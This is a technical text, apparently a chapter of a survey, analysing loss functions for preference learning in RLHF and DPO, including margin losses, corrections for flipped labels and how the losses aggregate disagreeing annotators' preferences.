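Sometimes the strength of a preference is known, for instance because annotators marked one answer as "much better". The loss can include this strength as a target margin m. The logistic loss then becomes log(1 + e^(m − z)), and the hinge loss becomes max(0, m − z). At z = 2, the slope of the logistic loss has size 0.12 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 3, so training keeps widening a difference that it would otherwise barely change. Lee and colleagues cite a reward model trained this way on pairs built from GPT-4's numerical ratings.

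With the hinge loss, the best difference z for a clear preference equals the margin m. With a margin in the logistic loss, a unanimous vote still gives an infinite difference, and σ(z) no longer matches the share of votes. For a 90% majority, a margin of 1 raises the best z from 2.2 to 3.1. Errors in the ratings also carry over to the differences, so an exaggerated rating leads to an exaggerated difference.

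Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, try to learn the strength when nobody recorded it. They give each pair its own scale s and minimise

s · log(1 + e^(−z/s)) + ρ · s

over both the utilities and s, which has to stay between two limits. The number ρ sets the price of a large scale. For a pair with a known p, they prove that the best z is s times the log-odds, and that s always sits at one of its limits. Close votes get the lower limit and clear votes the upper one.

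With limits of 0.1 and 5 and ρ = −0.5, the switch happens at a majority of 80%. A 79% majority gives a utility difference of 0.13, and an 81% majority gives 7.25. These utilities exaggerate the contrast between weak and strong preferences, and we can't read them as log-odds.

In real training each pair usually has a single label, so s can depend only on the model's current z. With the same settings, the best s grows in proportion to z, and the loss falls linearly with a slope of 0.2 until z reaches about 6.9. For contradicted pairs, the slope is 0.8. The method removes the saturation over a wide range, but a large s reflects the model's confidence rather than separate evidence of a strong preference.

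Hong and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, generating the labels from the true reward. The table shows the average true reward the robots earned under each method of choosing the reward model's settings.

| Robot | Selected by true reward: logistic | Adaptive | Selected by accuracy: logistic | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
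| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

The adaptive loss performed best every time, although it predicted preferences about as accurately as the logistic loss when Hong and colleagues selected by true reward. The robots benefited from better-sized utility differences, which accuracy doesn't measure. Learned scales also rose with the true strength of the preference and, on summarisation data, with the annotators' confidence.

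In dialogue, the method's DPO variant beat the starting model in 56.0% of cases, compared with 53.4% for ordinary DPO. But the method adds three settings, and Hong and colleagues had to tune ρ carefully. The robot labels also contained no errors, and a loss that keeps widening confident differences could also widen those that come from systematic mistakes.

### Linear weights for image models

The saturation problem takes a different form in image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and the version of DPO for these models uses the model's prediction error in place of the log probability. Here z is positive when training has reduced the error, relative to the reference model, more on the chosen image than on the rejected one.

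Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear-DPO* that the logistic loss is poorly suited to training image models. Language models mainly need to separate chosen from rejected responses, whereas image models need many small improvements in detail, which stop early when the gradient fades. The multiplier that plays the role of β is also very large, for example 2,500. It makes z swing widely and scales up every update, so earlier methods needed tiny learning rates.

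Linear-DPO drops the multiplier from the update size and replaces the weight σ(−z) with 0.5 − 0.2z. The new weight cannot go above 1 or below a small floor, and a floor of 0.01 worked best.

| z | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic weight | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| Linear weight | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The two weights are closer than the argument suggests. The linear weight is smaller between about z = 1.8 and z = 4.6, and above that range it is larger only because of its floor. Between its upper and lower limits, the linear weight is the slope of a squared loss with a target of 2.5, so Linear-DPO is similar to IPO, except that the floor adds a small push that never disappears.

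Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a small older model, on 851,293 image pairs. On one set of test prompts, its score on HPSv3, an automatic measure of human preference, rose from 3.71 to 5.25. Ordinary DPO reached 4.38, and fine-tuning without comparisons reached 4.73. On the larger SDXL, the advantage over DPO nearly vanished on three sets of prompts (7.162 against DPO's 7.157, 6.995 against 6.997, and 11.36 against 11.29).

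The method also replaces the fixed reference model with a slowly moving average of the model being trained, so the main results don't isolate the effect of the linear weight. In a separate test of four weight curves on part of the data, the linear curve scored highest. Raising the floor too far made the images worse.

### When ratings are available

If every response has a numerical rating, one can skip binary labels altogether. Pointwise regression fits the utility to each rating. Pairwise regression fits the utility difference to the difference between two ratings of responses to the same prompt, by minimising

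(z − (rating of A − rating of B))².

Neither has a problem with saturation, since a difference of 8 points remains distinct from one of 4. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which is better. Lee and colleagues (2026) explain when each performs better.

Pairwise regression helps when prompts shift the ratings of all their responses, because the shift cancels. Lee and colleagues consider a finite set of candidate utility functions, which may all be unable to represent the shifts. Their error bound for pointwise regression includes twice the mean squared error of the best candidate, which more data does not shrink. The bound for pairwise regression has no such term. They also construct a case in which pointwise regression keeps choosing worse responses even with plenty of prompts, while pairwise regression almost certainly makes no mistakes.

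Extra responses to the same prompts also help pairwise regression more than pointwise regression. The part of the bound that depends on the largest possible rating shrinks with the total number of responses for pairwise regression, but only with the number of prompts for pointwise regression. Neither method can learn about unseen kinds of prompts from more responses to the old ones alone.

Pairwise regression works poorly when responses to a prompt rarely differ in what matters. Suppose an answer in the right language is worth +w, one in the wrong language is worth −w, and 98% of answers are in the right language. Each individual rating gives an estimate of w, but the difference between two ratings does so only if exactly one of the answers is in the right language, which happens in 3.9% of pairs. In simulations with 200 prompts and 8 responses each, Lee and colleagues found that pointwise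 regression did better in cases like this when prompts did not shift the ratings, but pairwise regression overtook it as the shifts grew.

They then tested both methods on a language model's responses to 1,000 prompts, with ratings from three existing reward models. Each method learned a weighted sum of the language model's internal features and used it to pick responses to 200 held-out prompts. With 64 or more rated responses per training prompt, pairwise regression picked better responses than the other method under all three reward models. With 512 responses per prompt, its shortfall from the best available response was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% smaller than the other method's.

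A prompt with 512 responses has 130,816 pairs, but the software can compute the same loss in one pass by subtracting the prompt's average error from each prediction error. However, most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, far below the range where pairwise regression clearly performed better. With human ratings, the cancellation also requires the same person to rate both responses, because raters differ in leniency.

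## Losses built to withstand flipped labels

Most datasets contain labels rather than ratings, and some of the labels are wrong. With a flip rate of 20%, the logistic loss shrinks true utility differences of 4 and 1 to about 1.32 and 0.57. At a difference of 4, people who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose the better option 98.2% of the time. Flips lower the recorded share to 78.9%, so the fitted difference is log(0.789/0.211) = 1.32. However strong a preference is, its fitted difference can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

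A flip rate below one half preserves the order within each pair, because it never turns a majority into a minority, but it distorts the sizes of the differences. The larger difference is now 2.3 times the smaller one instead of four times. In the second stage of RLHF with β = 2, a true difference of 4 should multiply the relative probability of the better response by 7.4, but the fitted difference multiplies it by only 1.9.

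A limited model can get the order wrong too. Suppose the better answer is always the one with more correct claims, and the model computes utility as a · (correct claims) + b · (paragraphs). Three kinds of pair are equally common:

- The better answer has 20 more correct claims and the same length.
- It has one more claim and is five paragraphs longer.
- It has one more claim and is one paragraph shorter.

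With clean labels, the logistic loss approaches zero as a grows and b stays at 0, and the model ranks every pair correctly. With a flip rate of 20%, the best difference for every pair is 1.39. The first kind reaches it when a is about 0.07, so a stays small. The model then uses length to separate the second kind, which lowers the difference for the third. The minimum is at a = 0.076 and b = 0.188, which gives differences of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.11 for the three kinds. The model ranks every pair of the third kind in the wrong order, even though the flips are uniform and the data unlimited.

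### Two corrections that use the flip rate

If you know the flip rate ε, you can build it into the loss. Label smoothing treats each label as if a share 1 − ε of a vote went to the chosen option and a share ε to the rejected one:

(1 − ε) · loss(z) + ε · loss(−z).

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed what became known as conservative DPO, or cDPO, in 2023. Chowdhury and colleagues relate it to maximum likelihood. A recorded label has probability (1 − ε) · σ(z) + ε · σ(−z), so the exact loss is the negative log of that sum. cDPO instead averages −log σ(z) and −log σ(−z) with the same weights, which gives an upper bound on the exact loss.

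Their own method, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) · loss(z) − ε · loss(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

rDPO's loss, averaged over the flips, equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. For example, if the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 2, the ordinary logistic loss on the correct label is 0.127. With a flip rate of ε = 0.2, rDPO's loss is −0.540 if the label is correct and 2.794 if it is flipped, so the average is 0.8 · (−0.540) + 0.2 · 2.794 = 0.127.

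For the logistic loss, loss(−z) = loss(z) + z, so both corrections simply add a straight line to it:

cDPO: loss(z) + ε · z

rDPO: loss(z) − ε/(1 − 2ε) · z

At ε = 0.2, cDPO's added term is 0.2z, which penalizes large differences, and rDPO's is −0.33z, which rewards them. The table shows the differences each loss fits when the true flip rate is 20% and every pair has unlimited labels.

| Loss | True difference 1 | True difference 4 |
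|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.57 | 1.32 |
| cDPO, assuming 20% | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| rDPO, assuming 10% | 0.72 | 1.83 |
| rDPO, assuming 20% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| rDPO, assuming 30% | 1.71 | infinite |

cDPO makes the shrinkage worse, because the flips have already diluted the recorded percentages and smoothing dilutes them again. Its advantage lies in data with one label per pair. There the logistic loss keeps falling as z grows, whereas cDPO has its minimum at 1.39. A flexible model that memorises a wrong label therefore stops at a true difference of −1.39 instead of going on indefinitely.

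With one label per pair, rDPO behaves worse than the ordinary logistic loss. At ε = 0.2, its slope never falls below 0.33 in magnitude, so a flexible model keeps widening every difference, including those with flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

### Wrong guesses and small samples

Suppose the true flip rate is ε and one assumes ε′. If p is the share of people who choose A before any flips, rDPO's fitted probability is

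σ(z) = ½ + (p − ½) · (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′).

If the guessed flip rate is too low, some of the shrinkage remains. Guessing too high is more dangerous because the right-hand side can exceed 1, and then no finite z satisfies the equation. With a true rate of 20% and a guess of 30%, this happens whenever people choose the better option more than 83% of the time.

Even when the guessed flip rate is correct, rDPO can fail in the same way if a pair has few votes. At a flip rate of 20%, the expected share of recorded votes for the better option cannot exceed 80%, but the share in a small sample can reach or exceed 80%. If the true difference is 1 and the pair has ten votes, at least eight favour the better option 24% of the time, and rDPO then fits an infinite difference.

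The correction also makes the loss noisier. Its variance for one comparison is

ε · (1 − ε) · z² / (1 − 2ε)².

At z = 2, the rDPO loss has an average of 0.127 and a standard deviation of 0.75 for a flip rate of 10%, 1.3 for 20%, 4.9 for 40% and 10 for 45%. When the flip rate is near one half, rDPO estimates a small number by averaging large positive and negative ones. In Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee, the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for the indicator loss. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) analyses how performance on new data declines with the flip rate for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

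Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrections by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear gap in reward, including 10,000 for training, and then flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the average reward after 1,000 steps.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
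| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

Training a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning gave 0.78 with the ordinary logistic loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. Smoothing therefore helped when used to train a reward model, although it hurt DPO.

Larger models gained less from rDPO. Liang and colleagues compared it with DPO for two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. rDPO's win rate was lower than DPO's in all six combinations without added flips, and higher in all six with 40% added flips, by 0.5 to 10.8 percentage points. One would expect this from a correction that adds variance and helps overall only when there is a lot of noise to remove. At 40% flips, cDPO did worse than DPO for one of the models and better for the other. On UltraFeedback, the first model's win rate was 58.9% with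 cDPO and 82.7% with DPO.

### Preparing for the worst case

When the label error is known only to within a range, distributionally robust optimisation trains for the worst case in that range. Suppose a share q of labels favours A, and the correct share might be up to r higher or lower. For the logistic loss, the worst case adds r · |z| to the average loss. With q = 60% and r = 10 percentage points, the best difference z is zero, because the correct share could be as low as 50%. With q = 90% and the same r, the best z is 1.39, compared with 2.20 without the extra term. For a single label with positive z, the extra term is the same as cDPO's with ε = r. Label smoothing can therefore be justified as a precaution against label error, even though it doesn't undo flips.

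This kind of caution further shrinks differences that flips have already shrunk. The definition of the worst case also matters, because a method that shifts weight to the pairs with the highest loss would put extra weight on flipped labels, many of which have high losses. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu and Xie, 2025) adds a setting β′ to DPO that controls how far training relies on individual pairs. *DPO-PRO* limits the uncertainty to the preference probabilities, because earlier methods of this type were often too conservative and required too much computation. This is equivalent to DPO with a penalty for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. *Self-Concordant Preference Learning from Noisy Labels* (Shankar and Fiterau) goes further and trains against an adversary that assigns the labels.

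### Losses that need no flip rate

A symmetric loss, where loss(z) + loss(−z) is constant, has the same best solution with and without uniform flips, so nobody has to estimate ε. Besides the bounded sigmoid loss, there are two simple examples:

ramp loss = max(0, min(1, ½ − z/2))

unhinged loss = 1 − z

The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat on either side. The unhinged loss, which Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues proposed for classification in 2015, is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. It is convex, so it has no local optima, but it also has no minimum. For a 60% majority, the expected loss is 1 − 0.2z, which keeps falling as z grows, so the utilities need a limit. In DPO, the unhinged loss would give every comparison the same weight throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues tried this and found that the language model could degenerate.

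ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, mixes the logistic and bounded sigmoid losses:

4α/(1 + α)² · logistic + 4α²/(1 + α)² · bounded sigmoid.

Their usual setting of α = 14 makes the two weights 0.25 and 3.48. They keep a little of the logistic loss because it preserves close votes as close probabilities, which may protect minority views, and because its strong corrections help when labels are clean.

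The next table shows how strongly one comparison pulls z towards its label, measured as the negative of the loss's slope. The values for cDPO and rDPO assume a flip rate of 20%.

| Loss | z = −4 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
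| Bounded sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

rDPO pulls hardest on the labels that the model most contradicts, and relies on correct labels elsewhere to cancel the damage. The bounded losses largely ignore such labels. That protects a model that is right, but it also traps one that is wrong. If a model starts at z = −6 on a correctly labelled pair, gradient descent on z takes about 59 times as long to reach zero under the bounded sigmoid loss as under the logistic loss. Under the ramp loss it never gets there, unless other pairs move the utilities. DPO suffers less from this at first, because all its differences start at zero, where the bounded sigmoid loss pulls hardest. It is a bigger risk when someone continues training an existing reward model on corrected labels.

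Bounded losses also discard the strength of preferences. Majorities of 60% and 99% both push z towards infinity, so the final difference depends on how long training lasts and on whatever limits the utilities. Even with unlimited data, no symmetric loss can recover true differences of 1 and 4, but rDPO can if it is given the correct flip rate.

### Why one-sided errors can count as uniform

Annotators who favour the left-hand answer make errors in one direction only, but the effect on the risk is the same as that of uniform flips. The proof in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* relies on the fact that the order of the two options in a record doesn't affect the loss. One can therefore imagine swapping a random half of the records without changing the risk. Afterwards the better option is equally often in first and second place, and the errors fall equally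 on both kinds of record. If the better option was originally first in a share π of the pairs, with error rates of ε₁ for those pairs and ε₂ for the others, the combined flip rate is

π · ε₁ + (1 − π) · ε₂.

In the paper's example, the first option is better in 80% of pairs. Annotators label all of these correctly but mislabel half of the rest, so the overall flip rate is 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 10%.

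The flip rate can be the same on every pair only if annotators saw the options in random order. Shuffling the options afterwards doesn't help, because the loss is the same in either order. The paper mentions annotators who favour GPT-4's answers as a reason to study one-sided noise, but averaging over positions doesn't remove this bias.

### Testing symmetric losses

The same paper introduces SymPO (symmetric preference optimization), which is DPO with a symmetric loss in place of the logistic one. The first test trained a small neural network as a reward model on 10,000 pairs of images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for 100 epochs. The true utility of an image was its digit. The labels were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and then some were flipped at random. The table shows how often the network gave the larger digit the higher utility, averaged over five runs.

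| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Bounded sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The gap of about twelve points between ramp and logistic at 40% flips is far larger than the variation between runs, which was at most two points. The theory of symmetric losses does not explain this gap. With unlimited data and a flexible network, the logistic loss would also put the digits in the right order, because the majority label for each pair stays the same after the flips. A more likely explanation is that 100 passes gave the network time to memorise flipped labels, and that the logistic loss created much stronger pressure to memorise them than the bounded losses did.

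The unhinged loss did poorly without flips because minimizing it gives many digits the same score. The network's outputs could range only from −20 to 20, and the loss is lowest when each digit that wins more than it loses scores 20 and the rest score −20. This separates 5 to 9 from 0 to 4 but leaves ties within each group. Guessing on the ties would give 78% accuracy, almost exactly the observed figure.

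The second test used Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o mini judged whether the trained model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The test used only the loss component of ROPO, and it supplied rDPO with the true rate of added flips. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
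|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Bounded sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the bounded sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. These gains are much smaller than those on MNIST, perhaps because the language model was trained on each pair only once and had less opportunity to memorise. ROPO's mixture did slightly worse than the bounded sigmoid loss, but on HH-RLHF the difference was within the variation between samples.

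The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied only the generated responses, so they don't show how much results would differ if the models were trained again. All methods used β = 0.1, although the best β differs between losses. The bounded sigmoid loss has no curvature at z = 0, so at the same β it should restrain early drift from the reference model less than DPO does. This could explain some of its lead, which was already 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips. Wrong labels already in the datasets could also explain it.

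The rDPO result needs particular caution because the 2025 preprint, the source of all the figures here, gives the rDPO formula with a plus sign between its two terms, where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus. If the code also used a plus sign, the method in the table was a rescaled cDPO. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes a more modest claim than the preprint, describing SymPO's performance as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high.

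### Filtering out suspicious pairs

A robust loss limits the influence of flipped labels but still trains on them. The full ROPO method also tries to remove them, in a repeated cycle:

1. Train the language model with the mixed loss.
2. Drop the pairs with the highest losses, by default 20% of the data.
3. For each dropped pair, generate new responses to its prompt and match them with the two original responses, always labelling the original as better. Add the new pair with the lowest loss to the data.

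The third step keeps a prompt from being dropped just because its label was wrong. It also assumes that the model's new responses are worse than the originals, which becomes less plausible as the model improves.

On Reddit summaries with added flips, Liang and colleagues found that 60% of the pairs with the highest losses under ROPO had flipped labels, compared with about 34% under DPO. They attribute this to how well the bounded sigmoid loss separates clean labels from flipped ones, but the difference must come from training. The logistic loss, the bounded sigmoid loss and their mixture all fall as z rises, so they rank a given model's pairs in the same order. A model trained with the mixed loss learns fewer of the flipped labels, so those pairs still have high losses at the filtering step.

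Adding ROPO's components one at a time to Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, gave these win rates against an older OpenAI model:

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mixed loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Mixed loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Mixed loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the loss added 3.7 points and filtering added only 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component. Without added flips, the mixed loss was slightly worse than DPO.

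On the Reddit summaries, the full ROPO method won 75.8% of comparisons with 40% of labels flipped, against 49.6% for DPO. It was already 16 points ahead without added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original data contained many errors, though the new pairs may also have helped. They report in the 2025 published version that ROPO also outperformed the other methods under four more realistic kinds of noise.

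Choosing what share of pairs to drop amounts to guessing the flip rate. If 5% of labels are wrong and one drops 20% of pairs, at least three quarters of the dropped pairs had correct labels. Many of those will be pairs that the model ranked wrongly and could have learned from.

### When the flip rate depends on the pair

Xu and colleagues, whose noise model gives each pair its own flip rate ε, train with the exact likelihood. They call the method flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO, and its loss is

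−log[(1 − ε) · σ(z) + ε · σ(−z)].

If the flip rate is right, this loss recovers the true differences, as rDPO does. But unlike rDPO, it gives little weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts, because a flip is the more likely explanation. At ε = 0.2, the loss stays below −log 0.2 = 1.61, and its pull towards the label is 0.05 at z = −4, 0.30 at z = 0 and 0.01 at z = 4. As ε approaches one half, the pull disappears for every z. Above one half it reverses, so training favours the rejected option.

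Xu and colleagues learn the flip rates together with the language model. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so the first phase uses what the language model has learned early in training to fit the model that predicts flips. Training then alternates between the two models. In a test with 20% flips, accuracy was 97–98.6% with the first phase and 77–85% without it.

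The main experiments used simulated label errors. A small model assigned each pair a flip probability based on features such as length, and every label with a probability above 0.8 was reversed. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, with 40% of labels reversed. Accuracy is measured on clean labels, and the win rate is against the model before preference training.

| Method | UltraFeedback: accuracy | Win rate | HH Golden: accuracy | Win rate |
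|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| cDPO | 53.9% | 67.1% | 60.9% | 49.1% |
| rDPO | 47.7% | 57.8% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| ROPO | 54.1% | 67.3% | 62.0% | 49.2% |
| FA-DPO | 70.8% | 69.8% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

The other methods were unlikely to do well here because pairs above the threshold always get the wrong label, and no symmetric loss or single correction can handle a flip rate of effectively 100%. FA-DPO only had to learn a rule based mainly on length. Xu and colleagues made this harder by giving its flip model only the length features, but the predicted flip rates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. Without added flips, FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 2.3 points above the next best method's, while its win rate was about the same as DPO's. The experiments therefore show that FA-DPO can correct errors that follow a learnable rule, but they offer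 little evidence that human errors follow one.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2025), published in 2026 as *RE-PO*, estimates the reliability of labels without a simulated rule. It calculates the probability that each label is correct and weights the pair accordingly. Under the flip model, this probability is

(1 − ε) · σ(z) / [(1 − ε) · σ(z) + ε · σ(−z)].

With ε = 0.2, a label has an 80% chance of being correct if the model scores the two responses equally, 99.5% if it favors the labeled winner by 4, and 7% if it favors the other response by 4. The method alternates between updating these probabilities and updating the language model. Adding it to DPO, IPO and two related methods raised win rates by up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges the responses. The method provably finds the true noise level if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its predicted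 probabilities match the real ones. If the model is confidently wrong, the method will discount the labels that could correct it.

A method that lets flip rates vary by pair can also treat real preferences as flipped labels. Suppose people like extra detail in short answers but dislike it in long ones. A utility function that always rewards detail, combined with a flip rate near 100% for pairs of long answers, fits these labels as well as the true preferences do. With that fit, FA-DPO would reverse correct labels and train the language model to make long answers even longer.

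## When the disagreement is between people

Corrections for flipped labels assume that when two people disagree, one of them has made a mistake. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators want short answers, with a utility difference of 3, and 20% want detail just as strongly. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, rDPO recovers the majority's difference of 3 because it treats the minority's preferences as labeling errors. The ordinary logistic loss gives 1.22. Neither loss recovers the average over all annotators, which is 0.8 · 3 − 0.2 · 3 = 1.8.

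Whoever picks the loss therefore also decides, usually without noticing, how to combine the wishes of people who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, to this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a score learned from pooled comparisons depends on how developers sampled the pairs, modelled the labels and chose the loss, so it isn't a neutral "human preference". Most of this research aims to recover the average utility across people.

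### The logistic loss and the Borda count

When every pair gets the same number of votes, the logistic loss ranks options by their total wins, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this also holds when the votes come from people with different preferences, as long as the model can give each option any utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit utilities follow the same order.

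The table shows two populations in which people always choose the option they like more. The first comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, and the second has the same rankings but different utilities.

| Share of people | Ranking | Utilities of A, B, C in population 1 | Utilities of A, B, C in population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C | 10, 3, 2 | 10, 9, 0 |
| 30% | B, C, A | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 10, 5 |
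| 10% | C, B, A | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 5, 6 |
| Average | | 6, 2.8, 2 | 6, 8.9, 2.1 |

In both populations, A beats B and C with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 90%. With ten votes per pair, A has 12 wins, B has 13 and C has 5, so the logistic loss puts B first, about 0.15 ahead of A. The indicator loss follows all three majorities and puts A first. By average utility, the indicator loss gives the right order for population 1 and the logistic loss gives the right order for population 2. No loss can give the right order for both, because the votes are identical, and even a complete ranking from every person would not help.

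The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options with strong support and strong opposition. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users love long summaries (utility 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third have the reverse preferences, and the rest slightly prefer medium summaries (utility 1, against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of the votes against either alternative, so DPO ranks them first, as would the indicator loss.

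Near-duplicates can also change the Borda ranking. If we add two near-copies of B to the example with A, B and C, A wins 24 of its 40 votes and B only 23, so the logistic loss now puts A first. The indicator loss still gives the same order. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical problem, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy they describe is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking.

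People can also gain by lying. If more than a sixth of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B would lose enough votes for A to overtake it under the logistic loss.

### How the logistic loss weights people

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much each person influences the fit. In their model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, the weights differ from person to person, and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model. The aim is to recover the average weights. If the feature differences within pairs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the weights fitted with the logistic loss are proportional to

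average over people of (influence factor · the person's weights).

A person's influence factor is the variance of their choice on a pair, σ(d) · (1 − σ(d)), averaged over all pairs, where d is the difference in utility they assign to the two options. It is low for people with strong preferences, because σ saturates when d is far from zero and they nearly always choose the same way.

| Standard deviation of a person's utility differences | 1 | 3 | 10 |
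|---|---|---|---|
| Influence factor | 0.207 | 0.115 | 0.039 |
| Influence factor times standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The logistic fit still gives weight to people with extremely strong preferences, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that it ignores them. With Gaussian features, the influence factor falls only in inverse proportion to preference strength, so a person's total pull levels off at about 0.40 instead of vanishing. Someone whose preferences are ten times as strong pulls about twice as hard, whereas in a true average they would pull ten times as hard.

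Disagreement between people can change what the model rewards. Suppose half of all people have the utility 2 · accuracy − length, and the other half have a utility equal to length. The average utility is then equal to accuracy. If the two features vary independently and by the same amount, the influence factors are 0.141 for the first group and 0.207 for the second. The logistic fit is then proportional to accuracy + 0.23 · length, so it rewards length even though the average utility does not depend on it.

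Whether the weighting is a fault depends on whether consistent choices reflect strong preferences or careful annotation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a careful annotator with mild preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences. An equal average of Bradley-Terry utilities therefore gives careful annotators extra influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

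### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose an alternative, the sign estimator, which chooses the model with the highest total score, counting +1 for each label the model agrees with and −1 for each label it contradicts. This is the indicator loss with different constants. To show that it recovers the order of the average utilities, they assume that people's deviations from the average are symmetric. For every group that likes A more than the average person does, an equally large group must like it less by the same amount. Gaussian variation, which is standard in economic models of choice, meets this condition, and so does any population of two equally large groups.

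To prove this, let t be the average utility of A minus that of B. The share of people who choose A is the average of σ(t + d), where d is a person's deviation from t. When t is zero, the share is exactly one half, because each deviation is matched by an equally common opposite one and σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. The share rises with t, so a majority chooses A exactly when A's average utility is higher. The average utility function agrees with the majority on every pair, and therefore no function can contradict fewer labels. In the example with accuracy and length, the sign estimator correctly gives length no weight.

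The symmetry has to hold for utility differences, and symmetric opinions about each option don't guarantee this. Suppose three equally large groups give A utilities of −1, 0 and 1, and B utilities of 0, 1 and −1. Both options average zero, but B gets 52.7% of the votes because two groups prefer it by 1 and one group prefers A by 2.

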